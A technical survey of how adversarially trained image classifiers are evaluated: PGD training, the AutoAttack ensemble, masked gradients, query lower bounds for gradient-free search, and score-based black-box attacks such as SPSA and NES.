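# Gradient-free, black-box and decision-based attacks against adversarially trained networks

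## Adversarial training, attacker access and masked gradients

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class. A change too small for a person to notice can be enough to give a wrong class the highest score. Adversarial training, the main defence, trains the network to classify such altered images correctly. The most common version generates these images with projected gradient descent (PGD), an algorithm that follows the gradient of the network's error.

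Researchers then usually measure the finished network's robustness with PGD as well. But PGD may fail because training has spoiled the gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers can check for this with attacks that need no gradient from the network. Some use the class scores, some use only the predicted label, and some never query the network.

### Threat sets and robust accuracy

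A classifier gives an input $x$ a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the network correctly predicts class $y$ for $x$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call a second input $x'$ adversarial if the network predicts a class other than $y$ for it, it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, and it is a legal image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The inputs that meet the last two conditions make up the threat set.

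The distance is usually the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, or the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With either norm, $\epsilon$ must be small enough that the image's correct label stays the same. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out, and no classifier can reliably label the pictures after that.

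The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly at every point of the threat set. Nobody can check every point, so researchers run an attack, which is a search for an adversarial example, and count the inputs on which it fails. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network is not robust on that input, but a better search might have succeeded where this one failed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

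Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the error a name. They write $L$ for the expected loss at the worst point of the threat set and $\hat L(f)$ for the expected loss at the point that a particular attack $f$ finds, and they call the difference $L-\hat L(f)$ the network's obscurity to $f$. If the loss simply counts mistakes, then

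$$\text{robust accuracy measured with } f \;=\; \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{obscurity to } f,$$

and obscurity is never negative.

Mądry and colleagues' results for a single network show how stronger attacks lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network kept 93.2% accuracy against PGD with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100 steps. Twenty random restarts (new runs from fresh random points in the threat set, with any success counted) lowered these figures to 90.4% and 89.3%. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 89.3%, but these results don't establish how far below that it lies.

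Occasionally, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network trained for provable robustness. The proof covers 93.32% of the test inputs, and their combined attacks left 93.96% correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy lies within that 0.64-point range. PGD training alone provides no such guarantee.

Many papers on black-box attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the attack changes, instead of robust accuracy, and the two measures are easy to confuse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the main network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of the unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Out of 1,000 images, 873 would be correct before the attack and 458 after it, a drop of 415. The success rate is therefore 47.5% as a share of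 the 873 images classified correctly before the attack, or 41.5% as a share of all 1,000. Subtracting the robust accuracy from 100% gives 54.2%, which also counts the 127 images that the network misclassified before the attack.

### Training against PGD

PGD training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

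where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $S$ for the allowed perturbations and $L$ for a loss that grows as the network does worse on the correct class. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever images the attack produced. For the inner part they start from a random point near the image and repeat

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

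For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step $\alpha$. If the resulting image is outside the threat set, the projection $\Pi$ maps it back in.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on FGSM images with a large $\epsilon$, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD.

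The outer step uses Danskin's theorem, which lets the trainer treat the perturbed image as a fixed training image and still move the weights downhill on the min-max objective. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximiser. Real training has neither, and Mądry and colleagues justify the step empirically, on the grounds that the adversarial loss fell steadily. But this loss is measured at points PGD has found, so it can fall because the network has fewer adversarial examples or because PGD has become worse at finding them.

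Their settings became the standard ones, both in the $\ell_\infty$ norm:

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | PGD during training | Hardest PGD test | Robust accuracy in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (pixels from 0 to 1) | 40 steps of 0.01 | 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 steps of 2/255 | 20 steps | 45.8% |

Some papers round 8/255 to 0.031. The MNIST perturbation set is far larger, allowing every pixel to change by nearly a third of the range from black to white. Training needs no restarts within a batch, since each image gets a new random start each time it reappears. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

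### Three losses to climb

PGD climbs whichever loss the attacker picks, and the usual pick is the cross-entropy loss, the same one that training uses. With $p_k$ for the probability the network assigns to class $k$,

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i .$$

Every term of that gradient has a factor that approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. If a two-class network scores the correct class 2 higher than the wrong one, the wrong class has a probability of about 12%. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no predictions, but it increases the lead to 200 and reduces the wrong class's probability to near $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. PGD in the $\ell_\infty$ norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so it works as well with a tiny gradient as with a large one, but it can't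 move the input if the gradient is exactly zero.

This happens in published networks. Croce and Hein found that the cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel for a CIFAR-10 defence that Atzmon and colleagues released in 2019. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made PGD work again. Without this rescaling, a strong version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss only reduced accuracy from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. The same algorithm reduced it to 41.16% when maximising a different loss.

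Cross-entropy has a second weakness, unrelated to rounding. The point in the threat set where it is highest may be correctly classified, even when the set contains misclassified points. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) illustrates this with a one-layer network of three classes. As a made-up example, suppose the threat set contains a point with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the correct class first, and another with 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Only the second is adversarial, but the first has the higher cross-entropy (0.92 against 0.80), so an attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly would end at the first and report a failure.

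The margin loss avoids this, because it measures the thing the attacker wants:

$$\mathrm{margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

It is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the correct one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, are its usual source, and Uesato and colleagues use it with the sign reversed. It still grows and shrinks with the scale of the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle upset it too. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference of scores. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as $z_{\pi_1}, z_{\pi_2}, z_{\pi_3}, \dots$, their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

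$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}} .$$

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, where 5 is the correct class's score, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 changes the margin loss to −200 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. A targeted version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with one chosen in advance. Across the networks Croce and Hein tested, the margin loss gave results up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

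### Auto-PGD and the AutoAttack ensemble

Plain PGD also needs a step size, and a bad one can make a weak network look strong. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, sets the step size automatically, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps. It begins with a step of $2\epsilon$ and reviews progress at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-step run fall at steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change at that checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. A momentum term carries over part of the previous move.

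Auto-PGD's automatic step size gives a modest improvement over fixed-step PGD. Over 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. With DLR the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. The automatic step size therefore lowered accuracy by about one or two points, while the change of loss lowered it by about four or five. When a black-box attack beats PGD, PGD may have been maximizing the wrong loss.

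Croce and Hein then combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks into AutoAttack, an ensemble with no settings to tune.

| Attack | What it uses | What it looks for | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | gradients | highest cross-entropy in the threat set | 1 run of 100 iterations, no restarts |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | gradients | a chosen wrong class | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
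| FAB, targeted | gradients | the smallest change that alters the prediction | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | class scores | a lower margin for the correct class, through random square patches | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it, so the ensemble's upper bound on robust accuracy is at least as tight as that of its best member. On 49 networks from published defences, the ensemble found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points in 13. Square Attack is the only member that uses no gradients. It gets 5,000 evaluations of the network, while the other three together get up to 1,900 gradient steps.

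### What the attacker can see

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they need from the target, and most later work follows this classification.

- A white-box attacker has the whole network and can compute its gradients. PGD belongs here.
- A score-based attacker submits inputs and reads off the class scores or probabilities, as in Square Attack.
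- A decision-based attacker submits inputs and learns only the predicted label.
- A transfer attacker needs nothing from the target while searching. The attacker computes adversarial examples on another network, the surrogate, and hopes that they also fool the target.

*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark suite, uses the last three as its top-level division of black-box attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses coarser categories. It calls an attack black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, though they may be able to query it for labels or confidences. It calls an attack gray-box if the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture, or has data similar to the training data. Many transfer attacks are gray-box by this definition because the surrogate is usually trained on the same data as the target.

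An attack can also combine these categories. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) queried a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind for labels only, trained a surrogate on those labels and used it to compute adversarial images. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of these images.

An attacker with a network's weights can compute its scores, and an attacker with the scores can read off the label. A white-box attacker can therefore run any black-box attack and should never do worse than a black-box attacker. When a black-box attack beats a particular white-box attack, the white-box attack is not making full use of the available information.

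### Masked gradients

The term "gradient masking" goes back to Papernot and colleagues. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applies it to any defence that leaves a network without useful gradients for generating adversarial examples, although the examples still exist.

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, describe an image classifier that is switched from outputting "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" to outputting only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats as it did before the switch. An attacker who trains a smooth surrogate model and transfers adversarial examples from it will find many of those images.

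Goodfellow and Papernot reported that adversarial training can mask gradients unintentionally. Examples transferred from another model often succeeded where a direct attack failed. At the time, adversarial training mostly meant training on one-step attacks such as FGSM. PGD training has a better record. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. PGD training was one of the two exceptions. They measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 47% and wrote that they believed its gradients to be sound.

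Researchers who propose new defences now often run a gradient-free attack beside PGD to back up such a belief. A common choice is SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the scores of randomly perturbed copies of the image. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), an adversarially trained network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. SPSA rarely did better than PGD on individual images, which the paper counts as evidence against masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies the same test to a range of kernel methods and small neural networks, finds SPSA weaker than PGD on all but one type of model, and concludes that only that type masks its gradients.

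The 2019 test was much stronger than the 2026 test. It used a batch of 8,192 samples for SPSA, while the 2026 test estimated each gradient from 16 random directions. Such an estimate is very noisy in a space of several hundred pixels, and an attack built on it could easily do worse than PGD even on a network whose gradients were somewhat misleading. If the gradient-free attack outperforms PGD, the result is much easier to interpret, because the attack has found adversarial examples that PGD missed.

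Researchers usually test a PGD-trained network with the same attack used to train it, so a good result may mean that the network has few adversarial examples, or only that PGD can find few of them. What does a different kind of attack add to that result, and how strong must it be before its failure counts as evidence of robustness?

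## What theory says about searching without gradients

If Mądry and colleagues are right that no attack using only gradients finds much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every such first-order attack. This would not settle whether it also withstands attacks that use no gradients, and there is much less theory on that question.

### The first-order conjecture

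The evidence for the conjecture is a restart experiment. Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in each image's threat set, on both normally trained and PGD-trained networks. Each run continued until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, and they were much lower on the PGD-trained networks.

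The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the threat set, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The threat set therefore seemed to contain a great many separate maxima with similar loss values, and another first-order attack would presumably reach a similar maximum.

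Mądry and colleagues added that their exploration "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value". If the starting points that lead PGD to such a maximum make up a share $p$ of the threat set, then $N$ random restarts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. After 100,000 misses it is reasonable to conclude that $p$ is below about 0.003%. But 100,000 random starts can still miss a region that is wide in every direction, because volumes shrink very fast in high dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a box that spans half of the allowed range in every pixel fills only $2^{-784}$ of the threat set, or about $10^{-236}$.

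There are two other reasons for caution. The experiment measured cross-entropy, which can peak at a correctly classified point, so a narrow range of losses does not rule out a misclassified point elsewhere. Extra restarts also lowered the MNIST network's measured accuracy, so the starting point determined whether the attack succeeded on some test images.

Mądry and colleagues compare their first-order attacker with the attacker in cryptography, who is limited to polynomial computing time. The analogy is imperfect because the cryptographic class contains every polynomial-time algorithm, while the first-order class leaves out those that never compute a gradient. Even if the conjecture is true, it puts no limit on what random search can find. Mądry and colleagues did expect attackers without gradients to do worse than PGD, but they based this on the separate argument that an attacker with less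 information is weaker.

### Why a white-box attack can lose

Athalye and colleagues put this argument in terms of sets, with the black-box threat model as a subset of the white-box one. Write $R(a)$ for the robust accuracy that an attack $a$ leaves, $\mathcal{W}$ for all the attacks open to a white-box attacker, and $\mathcal{B}$ for those that need no gradients. Since $\mathcal{B}$ lies inside $\mathcal{W}$,

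$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{W}} R(a)\;\le\;\min_{b\in\mathcal{B}} R(b).$$

This inequality compares the best attack in each set. PGD is one member of $\mathcal{W}$, so the inequality does not imply that $R(\text{PGD})$ is smaller than $R(b)$ for a particular random search $b$.

A random search that beats PGD therefore provides different information from one that loses to it. Suppose PGD leaves a network with 50% robust accuracy and a random search leaves it with 47%. The true robust accuracy is at most 47%, so PGD has overstated it by at least 3 points. If the random search instead leaves 53%, it has overstated robust accuracy by at least 3 points, but the comparison doesn't show whether PGD has also overstated it, or by how much. Even then, the random search may have broken some images that PGD missed, so there is reason to count the images that survive both attacks as well as those that survive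 each one. If 1% of all the images survived PGD but not the random search, the combined figure would be 49%.

A win also leaves the cause open. PGD may have used too few steps or an unsuitable loss, or the gradients may really have been misleading. Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms of misleading gradients that can help decide:

- A single gradient step does better than many steps.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
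- A much larger $\epsilon$ brings no more successes.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.

They warn that the list may not cover every case. They believed that PGD training leaves gradients sound partly because, in their view, the evaluation by Mądry and colleagues included all of these tests.

### A loss with a flat middle

A one-dimensional example shows how PGD can lose to something much cruder. Let the attacker add a number $d$ between −0.3 and 0.3 to a single input, and let the loss be

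$$L(d)=\max(0,\,|d|-0.2).$$

The loss is flat for $d$ between −0.2 and 0.2, and outside that range it rises with slope 1 as $|d|$ grows. The network misclassifies the input when the loss is above 0.05, which happens when $|d|$ is above 0.25.

PGD starts from a uniformly random $d$. The flat part covers 0.4 of a range of 0.6, so with probability 2/3 PGD starts where the gradient is exactly zero and never moves. From any other start it climbs to an end of the range, where the loss is 0.1, and succeeds. Ten restarts all fail with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%.

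An attacker who sees only the loss could estimate the slope from two queries, as $(L(d+h)-L(d-h))/2h$. With $h=0.01$, the estimate is zero for every $d$ between −0.19 and 0.19, so the search stalls 63% of the time, almost as often as PGD. With $h=0.1$, it stalls 33% of the time. The estimate equals the slope of a smoothed loss, which is the average of $L$ over all points within $h$ of $d$. With a larger $h$, this average includes the sloped parts of the loss even when $d$ is further inside the flat part.

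A jump to either end point succeeds on the first query. Uniform random sampling is much less effective, because each sample has only a one-in-six chance of landing beyond 0.25. Ten samples all miss 16% of the time, which is worse than ten restarts of PGD. Trying the largest allowed changes helps in this example, while giving up gradients does little by itself.

Restarts let PGD succeed in one dimension, but they stop working when several coordinates have to be right together. Take $m$ coordinates and the loss $\max(0,\,\min_i|d_i|-0.2)$, which is zero unless every $|d_i|$ exceeds 0.2. A random start avoids the zero-loss region with probability $(1/3)^m$. For $m=10$ that is one start in 59,049, and 100,000 restarts still have an 18% chance of all failing. For $m=20$ it is one in 3.5 billion. The final losses of 100,000 runs would then almost certainly all be exactly zero, a tighter cluster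 than the one Mądry and colleagues observed, even though every corner of the threat set is adversarial. In their experiment, however, the loss climbed for some steps before it levelled off, so PGD was not stuck at the start.

The example also favors the jump, because any corner works. Suppose instead that every coordinate has to be close to +0.3, with the loss $\max(0,\,\min_i d_i-0.2)$. A random corner now succeeds with probability $(1/2)^m$ and a random PGD start with probability $(1/6)^m$. At $m=20$ these are about one in a million and one in 3.7 quadrillion. An attacker who tried 5,000 of each would almost certainly fail with both, and the agreement between the two attacks would give no evidence about whether the network is robust.

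Some of the symptoms that Athalye and colleagues list would also fail to reveal the problem. In the 20-coordinate example where every corner is adversarial, a single gradient step fails for the same reason as PGD, and 100,000 random samples include no adversarial example. A larger threat set is more revealing. If each coordinate may change by up to 1, a random start is good only 1.2% of the time, so PGD with ten restarts still fails about nine times in ten, even though the attacker can make very large changes.

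Flat parts like these can occur in real networks. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their PGD-trained MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes $\max(0,\,\alpha x-\beta)$ for a pixel value $x$, so it outputs zero until the pixel is bright enough. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\epsilon$ has its usual value of 0.3. A pixel at 0.1 can't reach the threshold, so the filter blocks every allowed change and provides real robustness. A pixel at 0.4 also has zero gradient, but the attacker can raise it to 0.7, past the threshold. PGD gets no gradient through this filter unless its random start puts the pixel above 0.5, which has a one in three chance of happening. The network has three such filters with different thresholds, so another one may still supply a gradient. The filters could therefore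 make the network more robust and also make PGD less reliable.

### What random search is guaranteed to find

Random search draws a random change, keeps it if the objective improves and discards it otherwise. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, proved a convergence result for methods of this kind, to which their own attack belongs. Let $g$ be the function the attacker wants to minimise, such as the margin of the correct class, and let $\delta_t$ be the random change at step $t$. Over a run of $T$ steps the step size is $\gamma_t=\gamma/\sqrt{T}$. The changes must average to zero and satisfy, for every direction $v$,

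$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|_2^2\le\gamma_t^2C,\qquad \mathbb{E}|\langle\delta_t,v\rangle|\ge\tilde C\gamma_t\|v\|_2 .$$

The inequality with $C$ keeps the changes small. The one with $\tilde C$ requires them to have some component along every direction, so that no slope goes unnoticed. If the gradient of $g$ also changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

$$\min_{t}\;\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2\;\le\;\frac{2}{\gamma\tilde C\sqrt{T}}\left(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})+\frac{\gamma^2CL}{2}\right).$$

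The proof bounds the expected progress of one step. A small change $\delta$ alters $g$ by $\langle\nabla g,\delta\rangle$, with an error of at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$. The uphill and downhill changes would cancel on average if the search kept them all, but it discards any change that increases $g$ and so keeps mostly the downhill ones. The expected decrease in $g$ per step is at least $\tfrac12\tilde C\gamma_t\|\nabla g\|_2-\tfrac12LC\gamma_t^2$. Since $g$ is bounded below, the gradient can't stay large for the whole run. Halving the bound on the gradient norm takes four times as many steps.

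The number of steps depends on the input dimension through $C$ and $\tilde C$. Andriushchenko and colleagues derive both for square patches of side $h$ in which every pixel gets its own random sign. With the best choice of $\gamma$, their constants imply that the number of steps grows in proportion to $2d^2/(ch^2)$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $c$ the number of colour channels. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d=3{,}072$ and $c=3$, this factor is 6,144 if the patch covers the whole image and about 6.3 million if it covers a single pixel.

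The result needs conditions that actual attacks do not meet:

- **Smoothness.** The proof covers networks with smooth activation functions such as softplus. Networks with ReLU activations, like those of Mądry and colleagues, have kinks where the gradient jumps.
- **No constraint.** The search in the proof may go anywhere, whereas an attacker has to stay inside the threat set. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that constrained problems of this type are notoriously harder.
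- **Shrinking steps.** In the proof all changes become smaller as the run gets longer. The real $\ell_\infty$ attack uses smaller patches as it goes on, but it still moves pixels between the two extremes of their allowed range.
- **Different sampling.** The real attack gives all pixels of a patch the same sign within each colour channel. If the gradient alternates in sign like a checkerboard, a two-by-two patch of one sign has no component along it, and the condition on $\tilde C$ fails. (The paper prints the pattern as $(-1)^{kl}$, which does not cancel over such a patch; $(-1)^{k+l}$ does.)

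The version with a proof is also slower. On a normally trained ImageNet network, it needed 153 queries on average, compared with 73 for the real attack.

More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that the search converges to a critical point, where the gradient is close to zero. Every point in the flat middle of the one-dimensional example is a critical point, so when PGD stalls there, it has already reached what the theorem guarantees for random search. The adversarial end points have slope 1, so they are not critical points. The convergence result therefore gives no reason to expect random search to beat PGD, and the shrinking steps in the proof exclude the large jumps that would carry random search out of a flat region.

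### How the number of queries grows with dimension

The simplest way to estimate a gradient from queries takes $d+1$ of them, one at the current point and one for each of the $d$ input values, with that value slightly changed. On CIFAR-10 that is 3,073 queries per step, so imitating 20-step PGD would take more than 61,000. The 5,000 queries that AutoAttack gives Square Attack would not be enough for two steps.

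Cleverer methods can't remove the factor of $d$ in general. For convex functions, which have no misleading local optima, *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) shows that any method using only function values converges more slowly than a gradient method by a factor of at least $\sqrt d$. The error of these methods falls with the square root of the number of queries, so they need about $d$ times as many queries to reach the same accuracy. This penalty matters for neural networks because computing a gradient takes about as much computation as a few function evaluations, rather than $d$ of them, which is why white-box attackers use gradients.

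Networks are not convex, and for non-convex functions the target in most of this theory is again a critical point. Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, prove that finding a point with gradient norm at most $\eta$ can require on the order of

$$\frac{d\,\Delta H}{\eta^2}$$

exact function values. Here $\Delta$ is the furthest the function can fall from its starting value, and $H$ limits how fast its gradient changes. The bound applies when $d$ is large enough compared with $\Delta H/\eta^2$ and the function is allowed to be steep enough. It covers randomised methods that may query any point they like. If each query returns a noisy value, $\eta^2$ becomes $\eta^4$.

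The worst-case function is a chain of stages. At each stage the search has to find a new random direction, and until it finds one, the function values carry no information about the next stage. Finding one direction among $d$ dimensions takes on the order of $d$ queries. Information from one stage does not help at the next, so the total number of queries is on the order of $d$ times the number of stages. This lower bound has the same order as the guarantee for random search with patches that cover the whole image, so in the worst case no method that uses only function values can do much better than that search.

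Xia and Yuan allow queries anywhere, but an attacker has to stay within a threat set. *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar bound, also proportional to $d$, for noisy functions and queries confined to a ball. An automated research system did nearly all of the work. The authors reviewed the result but do not plan to submit it for publication, so it deserves some caution until others have checked it.

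Zhang and colleagues also point out that a small ball may contain no critical point. A linear function with non-zero slope has none anywhere, but an attacker can easily maximize a linear loss, because $d+1$ queries give its slope and the maximum lies on the edge of the threat set. Lower bounds for finding critical points therefore don't directly give lower bounds for attacks.

If adversarial examples exist only near an isolated maximum, the attacker may have to solve a much harder problem. Xia and Yuan describe finding the global minimum of a non-convex function as generally intractable. The example with 20 coordinates near +0.3 shows why, because the values elsewhere don't indicate where to look. They also list an earlier lower bound that grows exponentially with $d$, even for the easier goal of finding an approximate critical point. The bound applies to functions with kinks, like those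 of ReLU networks, but only for deterministic searches, not random ones.

All of these are worst-case bounds, and ordinary problems can be far easier. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) replaces $d$ with an effective dimension, which is the largest value, over all points, of a sum of powers of the singular values of the function's second-derivative matrix. A function of 3,072 inputs with curvature 1 along ten directions and none along the others has an effective dimension of 10, and many fewer queries are enough. Square Attack's average of 73 queries on the ImageNet network is consistent with this, since such networks typically take about 150,000 input values. But that network was not adversarially trained, so the result does not show how many queries a PGD-trained network would require.

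### When the attacker sees only labels

With two classes, a label carries at most one bit of information, which allows a different kind of lower bound. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, count the label queries an attacker needs in order to cause at least half as many errors as the best white-box attacker could. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution and the training algorithm, but not the training set. After the queries, the attacker must commit to a perturbation for every possible input.

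With $q$ yes-or-no answers the attacker can tell apart at most $2^q$ cases, and so can choose among at most $2^q$ sets of perturbations. Suppose that any one set works against at most a share $p$ of the networks that training might have produced. Then an attacker who wants to succeed with probability $1-\kappa$ needs at least

$$q\;\ge\;\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{p}$$

queries. If $p$ is $2^{-100}$, about 100 queries are necessary, however clever the attacker is.

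The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the classifier. Głuch and Urbanke place two classes on parallel line segments in the plane. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example, so each example affects the boundary near it, and an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. If a straight line separates the same classes instead, an attacker can find the boundary with two binary searches, because each search locates one point on the line and two points determine it.

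They also study a network with quadratic activations that tells apart two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. They prove that the attack takes on the order of $d$ queries in a simplified model of the network's errors, and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough, since the ellipsoid has about $d^2$ parameters.

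In this framework, a classifier can have adversarial examples near a large share of its inputs and still resist any attacker who makes too few queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe a way to add randomness to any accurate classifier that raises the number of queries an attacker needs. A security engineer may find this useful as a defence, but a researcher testing whether adversarial examples exist can miss them simply because a label-only attack had too small a query budget.

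A failed attack proves robustness only if the attack always finds an adversarial example when one exists. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies such perfect adversaries. If one can succeed with a fixed list of queries, the labels at those points determine whether the classifier is robust. For a classifier on the number line that changes its label at a single threshold, the list contains only the two ends of the allowed interval. If a classifier's decisions can vary freely between the queried points, no finite list is sufficient.

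## How score-based attacks search

Any practical score-based attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so how to interpret a failure depends on how the attack searches. Some attacks use queries to estimate the gradient, then follow it to increase the loss, as PGD does. Others try large changes and keep the ones that help. If a network's loss is flat around an image, gradient estimation tends to fail along with PGD, but a large change may reach past the flat region.

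Either way, the attacker needs a number to improve, usually the margin between the logits of the correct class and the best wrong class. Bhagoji, He and colleagues point out in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* that class probabilities are enough to compute it. The logarithm of each probability equals that class's logit minus a constant shared by all classes, so subtracting one logarithm from another cancels the constant. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and the best wrong class 0.05, the margin is $\log(0.90/0.05)$, or about 2.9. The attacker can't compute the margin this way if the network rounds its probabilities to 1 and 0.

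### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker can estimate the gradient of the quantity they want to raise by changing one input value at a time. The estimate is more accurate if they query each value both raised and lowered by a small amount. For an input with $d$ values, this increases the number of queries per gradient from $d+1$ to $2d$, which is 1,568 for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image.

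Bhagoji and colleagues reduce the number of queries by dividing the input values at random into groups of $k$, moving each group together and giving every member the group's average slope. A gradient then takes about $2d/k$ queries. Another version measures the slope along the directions in which natural images vary most, but the attacker then needs a set of images similar to the training data. Multi-step attacks succeeded almost every time against undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with about 8,000 queries per image.

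SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, changes all input values at once. Each probe direction $v_i$ is a random list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the estimated gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x+\delta v_i)-f(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i .$$

The fraction is the slope of $f$ along $v_i$. It mixes the effects of all the pixels, but multiplying it by $v_i$ and averaging over many directions tends to cancel the other pixels' effects on each pixel's estimate. Natural evolution strategies (NES) use the same formula with normally distributed random numbers in place of the signs.

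It takes many directions for the errors in the gradient estimate to cancel. For a linear $f$ and $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{n/(n+d-1)}$, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. On CIFAR-10, where $d = 3{,}072$, this gives 0.07 for 16 directions and 0.85 for 8,192.

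The number of directions matters much more than the choice between SPSA and NES. Uesato and colleagues compared both on 100 ImageNet images and an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. With a batch size of 256, SPSA left 29% accuracy and NES 30%. With 8,192, both left 0%. ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes one input value at a time, left 72% and 10% at the same two batch sizes. Bhagoji and colleagues found SPSA less effective than their own method, but they describe it as using two queries per step, which gives a single direction and a cosine of about 0.02 on CIFAR-10.

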